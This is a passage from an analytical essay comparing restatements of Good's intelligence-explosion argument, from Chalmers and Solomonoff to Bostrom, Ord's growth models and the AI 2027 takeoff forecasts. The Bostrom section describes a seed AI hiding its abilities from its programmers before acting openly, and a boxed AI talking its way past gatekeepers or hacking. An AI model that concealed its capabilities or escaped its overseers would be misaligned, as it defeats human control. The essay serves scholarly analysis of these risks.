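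|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.33 | 2.59 | 107 | None |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.55 | None |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.18 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

The series in the middle row grows without limit, but it takes about 620 generations to double and about 60 billion billion to grow a hundredfold, so in practice it is hardly an explosion.

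In one of the 26 commentaries, the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because each machine must exceed the one before by at least δ. This is correct, but the objection then applies to the premise that there will always be such a successor. If returns diminish, at some point no machine can create a successor that is better by δ, and the premise is false. Chalmers accepts that one can question this premise but says that McDermott gave no reason to.

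How long a given number of generations takes also depends on the time needed to go once around the loop, which Ord calls the *generation time*. His examples range from seconds for rewriting the software around a model, through months for a better way of training one, to decades for a new way of making chips. Forty-nine generations would take about 12 years at three months each, and nearly a thousand years at 20 years each. Chalmers expects the later steps to be quick because AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than a brain.

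### Which capacities amplify themselves

Chalmers's proof works for any capacity that meets the definition, so the main difficulty is finding one. In his reply, Chalmers describes a parody of Good's argument that a teacher put to him at a talk in Berkeley. In the parody, people teach someone to be a superteacher, who is better at teaching than every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow.

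The parody has the same form as the design-only version of Good's argument, since both rely on a narrow skill that applies to itself, but few people would accept the parody's conclusion. Chalmers gives two reasons to resist it. First, it is far from clear that people can train a superteacher, which in his notation means that people's G′ for teaching may be no higher than their G. Second, the human brain limits what any pupil can learn, so a teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, in which case strict tracking fails.

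A defender of Good can answer that machine design, unlike teaching, is not limited to a fixed kind of brain. This is a reason to expect design to do better than teaching, but it does not show that design meets the definition, because a skill that can be used to improve itself may still run out of improvements.

Some narrow forms of machine design look more like teaching. Ord considers an AI agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. This loop can take seconds, but the model inside the scaffold stays the same. Ord expects some improvement but thinks the process is very unlikely to take off. If he is right, G cannot be skill at writing scaffolds. It would have to be a broader capacity that covers more of the work of building AI, including training new models.

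Chalmers is also willing to use very broad capacities. Several commentators objected that human intelligence is more than information processing, and the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield stressed understanding. Chalmers replied that the argument still works if understanding replaces intelligence, since systems with greater understanding will be able to create systems with still greater understanding. The form of the argument allows this substitution, but whether understanding amplifies itself is a new factual question, and the answer for programming does not settle it.

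### How far the premises can weaken

Chalmers weakens his premises in several ways, each of which asks less of the machine or of the world.

Tracking may hold in only one type of system, which Chalmers labels φ (phi). For example, programming ability might go together with scientific reasoning in systems that learn from a wide range of data, but not in programs that people write by hand. A series of learning systems could then make H explode, provided that each can create another of the same type. But if some other type of system improves faster or is cheaper, people may build that one instead, and G may explode there without H.

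H can also be replaced with H′, the ability to create systems with H. Design ability could then produce an explosion in abilities that the designers lack, as with the designer of specialists, whose translation machines translate better than it does. Chalmers says these abilities might appear in the main line of machines or in "a line of offshoots". However, the designers must choose to build the offshoots, so a machine that could create a great diplomat has no effect on the world's diplomacy if it never does so.

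Chalmers's argument also works if G and H amplify each other, so that systems with a lot of both can create systems with significantly more of each. For example, better AI might require progress in both programming and physics. This weaker requirement brings the argument closer to Good's, because the more abilities that have to grow together, the more the starting system resembles a machine that is good at everything.

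The process also does not have to continue forever. If a hundredfold increase in G is enough for the conclusion and δ is 1.1, tracking has to hold for only 49 generations.

The last weakening is that the starting machine may, in principle, be far below human level. In terms of G and H, it may be poor overall but better than people at programming, in which case it already satisfies the two premises. Or it may be worse than people even at programming but still able to create something better than itself. For example, a machine with a fifth of the human score would pass people after 17 generations of 10% gains. In this second case, the proof has to start from the machine instead of from people, and it needs a separate argument that a programmer with a fifth of the human score can improve on itself.

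Examples of the second kind are scarce. Chalmers mentions the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machines, theoretical programs that improve themselves, and notes that nobody had implemented them. Evolution might count as an indirect example, but Chalmers means a more direct kind of creation. Schmidhuber wrote in his commentary that his machines were well on the way to an intelligence explosion, and Chalmers answered that their implementation lagged far behind the theory.

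### The choice of scale

A parameter has to rank systems in the right order, and many scales give the same order. If machines score 100, 110 and 121 at programming, each scores 10% higher than the last. On a logarithmic scale the same machines score 2, 2.041 and 2.083, and the proportional gains shrink from 2.07% to 2.03%, so strict tracking fails although the machines have not changed. Chalmers suggests in passing that one might also require the numbers to correspond to how much of the capacity a system has, but he does not say how to establish this for programming.

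Part of the argument still holds with logarithmic scores, which grow by a smaller proportion each time but still rise past every limit. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does, meaning that each loosely tracks the other. If two measures of a machine are similar, one can use either to determine whether growth is unlimited.

When a measure of ability has a ceiling, whether ability explodes can depend on the scale used. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a world that consists only of chess, in which the perfect strategy scores 1 and nothing can score more. On this scale, a program that approaches perfect play does not explode. If the program is instead scored as 1 divided by the gap between its original score and 1, its new score goes to infinity. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program that moves from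 0.998 to 0.999 has become only slightly better at chess.

Hutter has the same concern about general intelligence. He and a colleague had defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and their measure averages a system's expected performance over all of them, giving simpler environments more weight. Scores always lie between 0 and 1, so nothing can be a hundred times as intelligent as a person who scores more than 0.01. Hutter does not conclude that an explosion is impossible, because people may be very low on the scale and small differences near the top may have large effects. Still, Chalmers has a further reason to prefer a specific capacity, because one of the most general measures proposed has a ceiling, whereas a score for programming ability might not.

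Hutter agrees with most of Chalmers's analysis but says that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" a proper definition of intelligence. In Hutter's summary, something like intelligence exists, many cognitive capacities correlate with it, these capacities might explode, and so intelligence might explode. This is a little unfair, because Chalmers designed the argument to work even if there is no such thing as intelligence, and its conclusion concerns G and H. But Hutter is right that the argument leaves open what an explosion would be like. If everything in a simulated world sped up equally, its inhabitants would notice nothing, and outside observers might eventually see only noise. Hutter asks whether this would be an intelligence explosion at all. Chalmers answers that even an explosion confined to a simulated world would probably have effects outside it, and that changes in algorithms would probably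 make a difference the inhabitants could detect.

The choice of H also gives Chalmers an answer to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too human-centred. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously. He does not mention H in the reply, but H serves this purpose in the 2010 argument.

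### When G explodes alone

The second premise may be false. Chalmers calls the ways it could fail *correlation obstacles*. For example, programming ability might grow without limit but bring no improvement in solving scientific or social problems, waging war or making peace. That would still be an explosion in the formal sense, but most people would have little reason to care about it.

Chalmers leaves the matter open but suspects that enough abilities will correlate with G "to ensure that if there is an explosion, it will be an interesting one". His main reason is that H′ can replace H. He offers this as a judgement, without citing evidence. He also thinks an explosion is more likely to be prevented by a lack of motivation, with people or machines deciding not to build the next system.

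Elsewhere in the paper, Chalmers is more cautious about narrow systems. In discussing whether to limit AI's abilities for safety, he says that the best path to intelligence may be through general intelligence, and that even if limited systems are feasible, "any intelligence explosion involving them will be correspondingly limited". This fits the formal argument, which predicts an explosion only in G and the capacities that G tracks.

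Ord describes a current form of the problem, in which a narrow measure of progress can go to infinity while a broader one stays finite. The narrow explosion then ends with the problems in its own domain effectively solved. His example of a narrow measure is computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Much recent progress in AI has come from training models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. On other tasks, performance may level off however much computing power a system has. Programming would then be a promising choice for G, because a computer can often test whether code works, but an explosion in programming ability might do little to help a system write history or judge a political compromise.

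## Restatements that make generality the outcome, from Solomonoff to Bostrom

Chalmers left open whether other abilities would follow the one that drives an explosion, but several writers assume they would. In their versions, the first machine may be weak or specialised, and its work on AI design starts an explosion that ends with a machine that surpasses people at nearly everything. These writers therefore treat generality as a predicted result of the explosion, whereas Good made it part of the definition of the machine that starts it.

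Good's definition requires both breadth across every intellectual activity and a level far above people's. A restatement can relax the level to include a machine with a small child's ability at everything, or relax the breadth to include a machine that far surpasses people only at writing AI software.

### Solomonoff's milestones

Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, set out a timetable for AI in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). His milestone A was the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, where modern AI research began. The others lay in the future:

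- B, a general theory of problem solving, which covers learning and the invention of new concepts;
- C, a machine that can "usefully work on the problem of self-improvement";
- D, a machine that can read almost any English text and store the contents in a usable form;
- E, a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability "in the areas for which it has been designed";
- F, a machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community;
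- G, a machine with many times that capacity.

Solomonoff expected the machine at milestone E to work in mathematics, science and industrial applications, and he wanted to start with computer science. This machine is much less capable than Good's, because it only equals people and does so only in some fields.

Good compared his machine with individual people, which left open whether it could out-design the project that built it. Solomonoff compared many copies of his machine with a whole profession, so no single copy has to be better than a person. He thought that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were responsible for progress in computer science, and that ten thousand copies of the machine could match them about ten years after milestone E.

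Growth then feeds on itself. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is the rate of spending on AI, and *R* = 1 buys the equivalent of the whole human community each year at the starting price. Solomonoff's equations are

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

Spending adds machines to the community, and a larger community makes computing cheaper faster. He set *A* at (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17, so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years, as he believed was happening in 1985. Together the equations give

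dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R,

and *c* becomes infinite after a finite time. That takes 4.6 years if *R* is 1, 11.1 years if it is 0.1 and 21.5 years if it is 0.01. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he thought that growth of at least a hundredfold within 11 years was very likely.

These equations cover only computer science. Yet Solomonoff asks what would follow from "a scientific community equivalent that is 100 times as large", and compares the result to a century of inventions, from relativity to the laser, arriving in a single year. The community that grew a hundredfold in his model had several thousand members, and a hundred times that number is still far fewer than a hundred times all the world's scientists. He narrows the gap a little in an afterthought to the essay, where he suspects that one large machine would be much more productive than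 the same computing power split among separate minds, because its parts could share everything they knew.

Solomonoff also needs the machines to be able to move from computer science to physics or engineering. He expects this because of two early milestones in his timetable. The general theory at milestone B gives the machine a method that works in any field, and the reading at milestone D gives it the knowledge. The machine's abilities are therefore already mostly broad before the loop starts, and the later growth raises their level. Solomonoff considered a route without a general theory, the Japanese "fifth generation" project, which aimed to put many expert systems into one very fast computer. He expected it to have serious limitations if, as many suspected, the unconscious mind works differently from the conscious one, because expert systems imitate only conscious reasoning.

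### Yudkowsky's seed AI

Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for a system that starts out weak and improves its own design. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines it as an artificial general intelligence that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help. It would probably begin with "a minimal intelligence" and reach or pass the human level after many rounds of rewriting. By this definition, a seed AI starts with the breadth of Good's ultraintelligent machine but not its level of intelligence.

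In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) wants AI projects to start with generality because he regards intelligence as a system of interdependent parts, like a body, which stops functioning if it loses its heart. Evolution built complicated animals without general intelligence and produced it late, but he thinks an AI project is more likely to go "from a primitive general intelligence into a complex general intelligence". The right parts, even in crude form, might work together as a "complete but imbecilic mind". Any intelligence this mind has, "no matter how primitive", then becomes a tool for building more.

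Yudkowsky thought a crude seed AI would need its programmers' help until it could make improvements large enough to lead to others. In a passage that the online book *Intelligence Explosion* quotes, he calls a newly built AI a baby and says that if it had to improve itself "it would almost immediately flatline".

Yudkowsky's example of a flatline is Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that used rules of thumb and could modify them. Solomonoff reported in 1985 that Eurisko had succeeded in several problem areas but that Lenat had been unable to get it to devise good rules for itself. Yudkowsky argues that such a program makes a few useful changes to itself and then stops improving because it is so much weaker than the people who wrote it. But Eurisko was also narrow, and the case does not show whether it stopped because it was too weak or because it had nothing outside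 its own small domain to draw on.

The seed AI argument therefore depends on a threshold beyond which self-improvement keeps going. In an analysis of self-improving AI, Hall calls a system beyond this threshold "universal" and warns against assuming that people have reached it. If people can eventually build a machine equal to themselves, that machine could also build its equal, but this does not mean that either people or the machine could improve themselves without limit.

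### A capacity for AI design

In their survey *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon state the trigger more narrowly, as a "better-than-human capacity for AI design". This is the design-only premise in almost the same words, limited to AI design.

MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* has the same trigger and shows how breadth returns to the argument. It is a public introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose founding Yudkowsky led. It opens with Good's passage, including the full definition but not the condition about control. The next paragraph begins "The argument is this" but gives a different argument from Good's. People may one day design a machine that "surpasses human skill at designing artificial intelligences". This machine could improve its own intelligence better than people can, and so become even better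 at improving itself, until it was "vastly more intelligent than the smartest human being on Earth".

The starting machine surpasses people at one activity, but the resulting superintelligence is, by MIRI's definition, much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field", including social skills. The word "intelligence" connects the two. Like Hutter, MIRI defines it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so a machine that improves its intelligence becomes broader by definition. Chalmers's separate capacities G and H leave open whether a machine that excels at AI design would improve its intelligence in this sense or only its skill at AI design. The FAQ does not raise this question. It presents the new argument as an explanation of Good's, without warning readers who accept the conclusion because of Good's definition that the argument no longer uses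 it.

The book *Intelligence Explosion* does something similar on a smaller scale. It describes an AI that its programmers develop until it can improve itself, and uses Good's term for the result, although Good's machine already surpassed every person at every intellectual activity before the explosion began.

### Bostrom's definition and his takeover scenario

The best-known restatement is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a superintelligence as a mind that far outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest". This is close to Good's definition, with "virtually all" in place of "all". Bostrom qualifies the term when he means something narrower, and would call a machine that surpassed people only at engineering an "engineering superintelligence".

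Bostrom's definition describes where the process ends. For its start, he adopts the idea of a seed AI, which must eventually understand its own workings well enough to devise new algorithms for itself. He allows that it might get there either by reaching enough general intelligence across many domains or by crossing a threshold in one relevant domain, such as computer science or mathematics. An explosion could therefore begin with a system that is below human level in most respects but has "a domain-specific talent for coding and AI research". In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, a long review of Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) finds that nearly all the book's core ideas had appeared in Yudkowsky's work before or at about the same time. But Bostrom is more permissive about the seed than Yudkowsky was in 2002, because he does not require it to be a whole mind.

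Bostrom also quotes Good's definition in full in his first chapter. Like MIRI, he states his starting point but does not present it as a departure from Good.

In Bostrom's takeover scenario, programmers do most of the work on the seed AI at first. At some point it "becomes better at AI design than the human programmers", and an intelligence explosion follows. Bostrom uses "superpower" for a skill at which a system greatly excels, and he lists six: intelligence amplification, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. The AI first gains intelligence amplification, the skill of making a system more intelligent, and uses it to develop the other five. It then makes a long-term plan, conceals its abilities from the programmers and finally acts in the open.

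Bostrom's model of the intelligence explosion does not show that an AI that gets better at designing AI also gains other abilities. He writes the rate of change in intelligence, *I*, as "optimization power", meaning skilled design effort, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving the system. Once the AI does its own improvement, he assumes that its design effort equals *I*. In one illustration, outside effort doubles the AI's intelligence every 18 months until the AI contributes as much as everyone else. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and a thousandfold increase from that point takes just under 18 months. The curve would be the same if *I* stood for design skill alone. But Bostrom uses *I* for both the AI's skill at redesigning itself and the intelligence that results, so his equations cannot represent a machine that becomes a thousand times better at designing AI and no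 better at diplomacy.

### From designing AI to everything else

Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, which covers what it can do now, from its indirect reach, which covers what it could do after building whatever it needs. He argues that a system good enough at making itself more intelligent could go on to build any other intellectual ability, so its indirect reach covers them all. The seed AI might at one stage be good at mathematics and poor with people, like a stereotypical computer enthusiast, but it could build itself new modules for empathy or political judgement when it needed them.

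Bostrom introduces indirect reach in an earlier chapter, where he compares three kinds of superintelligence: a mind like a human one but much faster, a very large group of smaller minds, and a mind of higher quality. He says any of these could in time create the others. Wilks (2019), in a lecture at Gresham College, called this an odd conclusion. Even if it is right, all three kinds are general from the start. The fast mind, for example, can do everything a human mind can do, so it does not follow that a specialist in AI design has the same reach.

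The economist Robin Hanson doubts that intelligence amplification is a single skill. In a passage quoted in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), he describes intelligence as a name for being good at many tasks through having many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". Some of Bostrom's own evidence supports this. He mentions people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise simple tunes but are normal in most other ways, and concludes that general processing power is not enough and that the brain also needs specialised circuits. If each ability needs its own circuits, an AI has to build and test each of them. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* adds that human abilities sometimes inhibit one another, so a new module could make an old one worse.

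Building an ability also takes material to learn from. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group on the book, points out that accumulated knowledge, rather than changes in human intelligence, explains how much more people can do now than 20,000 years ago. An AI would need that knowledge too, and some of it, such as how a particular ministry really makes decisions, may not be in any text.

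Like the designer of specialists, it also needs a way to tell whether a new module works. It can time a sorting algorithm in moments, but the final test of a persuasion module is whether it persuades people, who respond at human speed. An hour's conversation would last about 14 months for the mind Bostrom imagines, which runs 10,000 times as fast as a brain. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, makes the related objection that people learn mostly from practice and setbacks, which fast reading does not replace.

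The step looks hardest in Bostrom's case where the programmers keep the AI on an isolated computer and it lacks the social skill to talk its way out. He suggests it might first use intelligence amplification to acquire that skill. But it could learn only from the data its makers had given it and from practising on a few gatekeepers, and a clumsy attempt could alert them.

Bostrom's book supplies much of a good reply. An AI that designs AIs can improve the learning method that produces many abilities, rather than write a separate program for each, and then apply that method to what people have already recorded. Bostrom expects a system that reaches human level to absorb a great deal from the internet quickly. Copies of an AI can pool what they learn, so a million short conversations held at once could replace years of experience for one mind. The abilities also don't have to arrive in a fixed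 order. An AI can practise hacking on computers, without any people, and successful hacking could give it the data and contacts it needs to learn the rest. Ordinarily it would not have to break out, because its developers would want it to be useful and would supply data and users.

This makes the step plausible for a system that designs learning machines and has wide access to the world. It applies less to skills with slow or unclear results, such as negotiating a treaty that lasts for decades. Running a million copies of the system would allow a million conversations in a day, but it wouldn't reveal within a year whether a thirty-year treaty will hold.

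The argument also depends on how broad the starting skill is. Bostrom includes AI programming in intelligence amplification, along with research on cognitive enhancement and on how groups of people form accurate beliefs. He thinks a machine with any one of the six superpowers would probably be "AI-complete", which means as hard to build as a machine with general human ability. If he is right, the AI may already be quite general when it begins to acquire the other five, and so has little generality left to gain. But then the argument no longer starts from a narrow talent for coding. If the starting skill really is narrow, the system has to acquire most of its breadth afterwards.

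Elsewhere in the same chapter, Bostrom calls it conceivable that an engineering AI could be superhuman at technology research but lack skills in other areas. He adds that it might need a wide range of abilities to interpret requests, predict how a design will behave in use and deal with unexpected faults. He does not apply this point to AI design, although a machine that designs AI systems for people to use would have to do all three.

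## Restatements built on automating AI research

Bostrom's seed AI starts with a talent for AI design, which is hard to define and harder to test for. Several later writers start instead from the work that AI researchers do. In their versions, the process begins when AI systems can do that work. This narrows the scope of Good's word "all", because the systems may have to do all the tasks of AI research, but they don't have to write poetry or manage hospital budgets.

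Starting from a job also makes the argument easier to quantify. Economists have long studied how progress depends on the number of researchers, and forecasters can apply the economists' equations to a workforce of machines.

### Doing the work of AI researchers

AI research includes devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. Drexler argues that separate systems can do these tasks and that "none requires universal competence". A program that finds better network designs does not need to know how to lay out a chip or advise a customer. As programs take over one task after another, each hour of human work produces more progress in AI, and Drexler sees no obvious limit to this.

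In this picture, a better training method leads to a better program for designing networks, which helps researchers find a still better training method. The improvement happens across the whole research community, as it does today, so no machine has to improve itself. People remain involved, but their work shifts from building systems to describing what they want and judging the results.

Drexler also draws support from the usual stories of an AI takeover, including Bostrom's, in which the AI becomes good at improving AI before it becomes good at planning or seizing control. Its developers would therefore have a powerful tool for AI research first, and Drexler expects them to use it for ordinary development work. He thinks they would gain nothing by enclosing it in a general agent that rebuilds itself.

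Drexler's argument gives good support for the claim that no single component has to be general, but weaker support for the claim that the components will together cover the whole job. He reasons that if people can automate any given set of human tasks, they can also automate any set of AI research tasks, and in the limit all of them. He does not say how long that would take, and a few tasks that are hard to automate could hold back the rest.

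Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set a broader standard in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021). He described AI, either one system or a collection, that can do essentially everything people do to advance science and technology. He called it PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", to avoid some of the baggage of the debate over "artificial general intelligence". He argued that this century could be the most important in history even without general AI, and that something narrower "would be plenty".

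PASTA covers much more than AI research, so it supports more of Good's conclusion. It would produce new vaccines and mathematical proofs as well as better machines, but people would still have to do political work such as writing constitutions.

In another respect Karnofsky asks for less than Good did, because PASTA only has to match people at research, including research on how to make more PASTA systems. People can copy software much faster than the human population grows, so more ideas would lead to more PASTA systems, which would lead to more ideas. Karnofsky allows that PASTA systems might also edit their own minds and set off an intelligence explosion, but he does not rely on this. Solomonoff's 1985 argument also relied on copies of a human-level machine, ten thousand of them.

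Karnofsky says that his argument needs only something narrower than general AI, but he does not predict that people will build narrow systems. In one route he describes, developers train separate AIs to write papers, criticise blueprints, judge other AIs' work and manage the other AIs. In another, AIs first acquire general skills, such as learning from textbooks and brainstorming, and then learn science much as a student does. A PASTA system built this second way would be close to the general learner that Good had in mind.

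### A growth model for machine researchers

Adding machine researchers may not accelerate progress, because research may get harder faster than their number grows. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve the algorithms and training methods behind AI at an accelerating pace without any increase in computer hardware. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) conclude from existing estimates that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

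Ord, in his paper for the research organisation Forethought, reviews the mathematics behind this line of work. It starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *A* is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises over time, *t*.
- *L* is the number of researchers.
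- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) measures how well extra researchers add to the total. It is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers make progress 1.74 times as fast.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. It is greater than 0, because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first.

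With a fixed number of human researchers, the percentage growth in *A* slows as *A* rises, because each further improvement takes more work. Jones attributed the steady growth of technology to population growth, which kept adding researchers.

AI could add researchers much faster. Ord credits Davidson and other colleagues with a way to put this into the equation. They assume that AI systems can already do research as well as a person, and they let *A* stand for the systems' computational efficiency. If *C* is the computing power available for AI research, then the amount of AI labour is

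L = CA.

When *A* doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing *L* with *CA* in Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β).

If *C* stays the same, δC^λ is a constant, which Ord calls *k*. He also writes *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β, so the equation becomes

dA/dt = kA^r.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(λ − β). This rate rises with *A* if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so growth is faster than exponential exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when *r* is greater than 1.

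Each doubling of *A* doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies their combined effort by 2^λ. It also uses up some of the easier ideas, which makes the next percentage gain 2^β times as hard. Progress accelerates only if the extra effort outweighs the extra difficulty.

### What a small difference in *r* does

Suppose that *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 per year. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.3. Exchanging the two values gives an *r* of 0.7. For any *r* other than 1, the solution to the equation is

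A(t) = [1 − (r − 1)t]^(−1/(r − 1)).

When *r* is 1.3, the expression in square brackets falls to zero after 1/0.3 (about 3.3) years, and *A* becomes infinite. When *r* is 0.7, the expression keeps rising, and *A* reaches about 10 by then. The table also includes exponential growth, where *r* is 1.

| *r* | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 3.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
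| 1.0 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 | 27 |
| 1.3 | 3.3 | 21 | 2,154 | 4.6 million |

The doubling times explain the difference. When *r* is 1.3, the first doubling of *A* takes about 7.5 months, and each later doubling takes 19% less time than the one before. When *r* is 0.7, the first doubling takes about 9 months, and each later one takes 23% longer than the one before.

After one year the three cases are still close together, and real measurements of AI progress are rough. Ord warns that near the threshold, small measurement errors can hide the difference between an explosion and a slowdown. The values of λ and β might also change as research advances. He therefore thinks a measurement over a limited period cannot determine whether an explosion is under way unless one already knows the form of the equation.

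### More researchers or better ones

*A* measures efficiency because there is a simple rule for turning it into labour. If a system needs half as much computing power, twice as many copies of it can run on the same hardware. Intelligence has no comparable rule, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers equal one who is twice as intelligent, or even what "twice as intelligent" means.

However, the model describes only part of what Good predicted. When *A* reaches 1,000, the same computers do a thousand times as much research, but no AI researcher is any cleverer. Ord remarks that this "isn't really a model of an intelligence explosion at all" and calls it an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on raising their own intelligence and would presumably do so where that helped more. But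 he adds that nobody has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion in this way.

A labour explosion removes the worry that Good's machine might be a worse designer than the project that built it, because a big enough population of machine researchers would outproduce any project. But the extra output may come only from extra speed, which Chalmers did not count as extra intelligence. A workforce a thousand times larger might find in a year what human researchers would have found in several centuries, without finding anything they could not have found eventually.

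The model also doesn't include any abilities outside research. It starts with AI that can do AI research as well as a person, and it would give the same results if that AI could not translate a sentence. This premise is weaker than the design-only premise in one way, since it requires AI to match people rather than surpass them. But the AI must match them across all of AI research, so a system that excelled at a single part of the work, such as chip layout, would not be enough.

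### How long each cycle takes

The infinite value in the worked case depends on treating improvement as continuous. AI systems improve in steps, because someone has to develop and train each new version before it can contribute to the next. Suppose the gains arrive every three months, and each is a quarter of the yearly rate at that point. With *r* at 1.3, *A* is about 66 after three years, instead of 2,154. After four years it is about 1,600, although the continuous version became infinite eight months earlier.

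The stepped version still grows faster than any exponential, but it never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of steps fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. Ord shows that a true singularity, in which *A* passes every finite level by a fixed date, requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite period. If the first cycle takes two years and each later cycle takes half as long as the last, they all fit into four years. If the cycles take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no singularity however large the gains are.

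If infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period, even adding 1 to *A* each time produces a singularity. Eth and Davidson considered a process of this kind, in which AI systems make small changes that let developers train and run the next generation faster. Ord notes that the two do not expect such improvements to continue forever, and he thinks it very unlikely that any generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero.

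If generation times reach a floor, Ord thinks growth could start at the exponential rate that human researchers achieve, accelerate as AI systems shorten the cycle, and then settle at a much faster exponential rate. It would finally level off near some ceiling. That ceiling might be set by the hardware or by a lack of training data, and it could be well below the limits of intelligence.

None of this rules out Good's conclusion, which requires a large lead over people, not an infinite one. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade's worth of human-only progress every year.

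### From superhuman researcher to general superintelligence

*AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop over the following few years, addresses when AI systems would become better than people at AI research and when they would become good at other things. A model of efficiency cannot show either. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate how long the scenario's main stages would take.

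They start from a "superhuman coder", which can do the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. The company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. People still choose the experiments at this stage. A "superhuman AI researcher" can also choose the experiments.

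For Kokotajlo and Lifland, a "superintelligent AI researcher" is vastly better than the best human researcher. On a logarithmic scale, its lead over the best researcher at the company is twice that researcher's lead over the median one. If the best researcher is ten times as good as the median, the machine is a hundred times as good as the best. "Artificial superintelligence" requires a lead of this kind at every cognitive task. This definition is very close to Good's, but it replaces his "far" with a number.

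For each stage of AI capability, the AI 2027 takeoff forecast estimates how much AI speeds up software progress and how long people would take to reach the next stage without AI help and with a fixed supply of computing power. Its dates are medians and assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

| Stage | Speed-up of software progress | Human-only time to the next stage | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
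| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no delay | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 times | Not applicable | April 2028 |

Good's machine comes at the end of this sequence, when the explosion is already well under way. The forecast also treats the step from AI research to everything else as a large amount of work. People would need a median of 95 years for it, the longest time in the table. The forecast has it taking only about five months because the machines make progress at 250 times the human pace.

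The conclusion depends heavily on the 95-year figure. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for that figure is 2.4 years to a million years. Even at 2,000 times the human pace, a million years of progress would take 500 years. Their 80% range for the arrival of artificial superintelligence therefore runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. They acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. The forecast gives a reason to expect breadth to follow research ability but does not establish how soon.

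The same forecasters have since replaced this model with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Fully automating coding makes experiments faster to carry out, while better taste makes each experiment more valuable. In the new model, taste alone can produce an explosion if AI systems' taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. This condition resembles the comparison between λ and β, but it concerns the quality of the researchers as well as their number, so the new model comes closer to an intelligence explosion than the efficiency model does.

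General ability remains the least developed part of the model, which mainly tracks how well AI systems can automate and speed up AI research. The forecasters say they calculate its milestones for general capabilities "very roughly". At one end of their simulations, artificial superintelligence arrives a few months after a superhuman AI researcher; at the other, the explosion stalls until more computing power is available. Lifland, adjusting the results by his own judgement, gave a 30% chance that artificial superintelligence would follow within a year of fully automated coding, and a 60% chance within three years.

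The new model also moved the expected date for fully automated coding from the earlier model's 2027 or 2028 to 2032. In 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that coding agents had since improved faster than the forecasters expected. These revisions change when the sequence might start but do not bear directly on how long general ability would take to follow.

### From software to chips and factories

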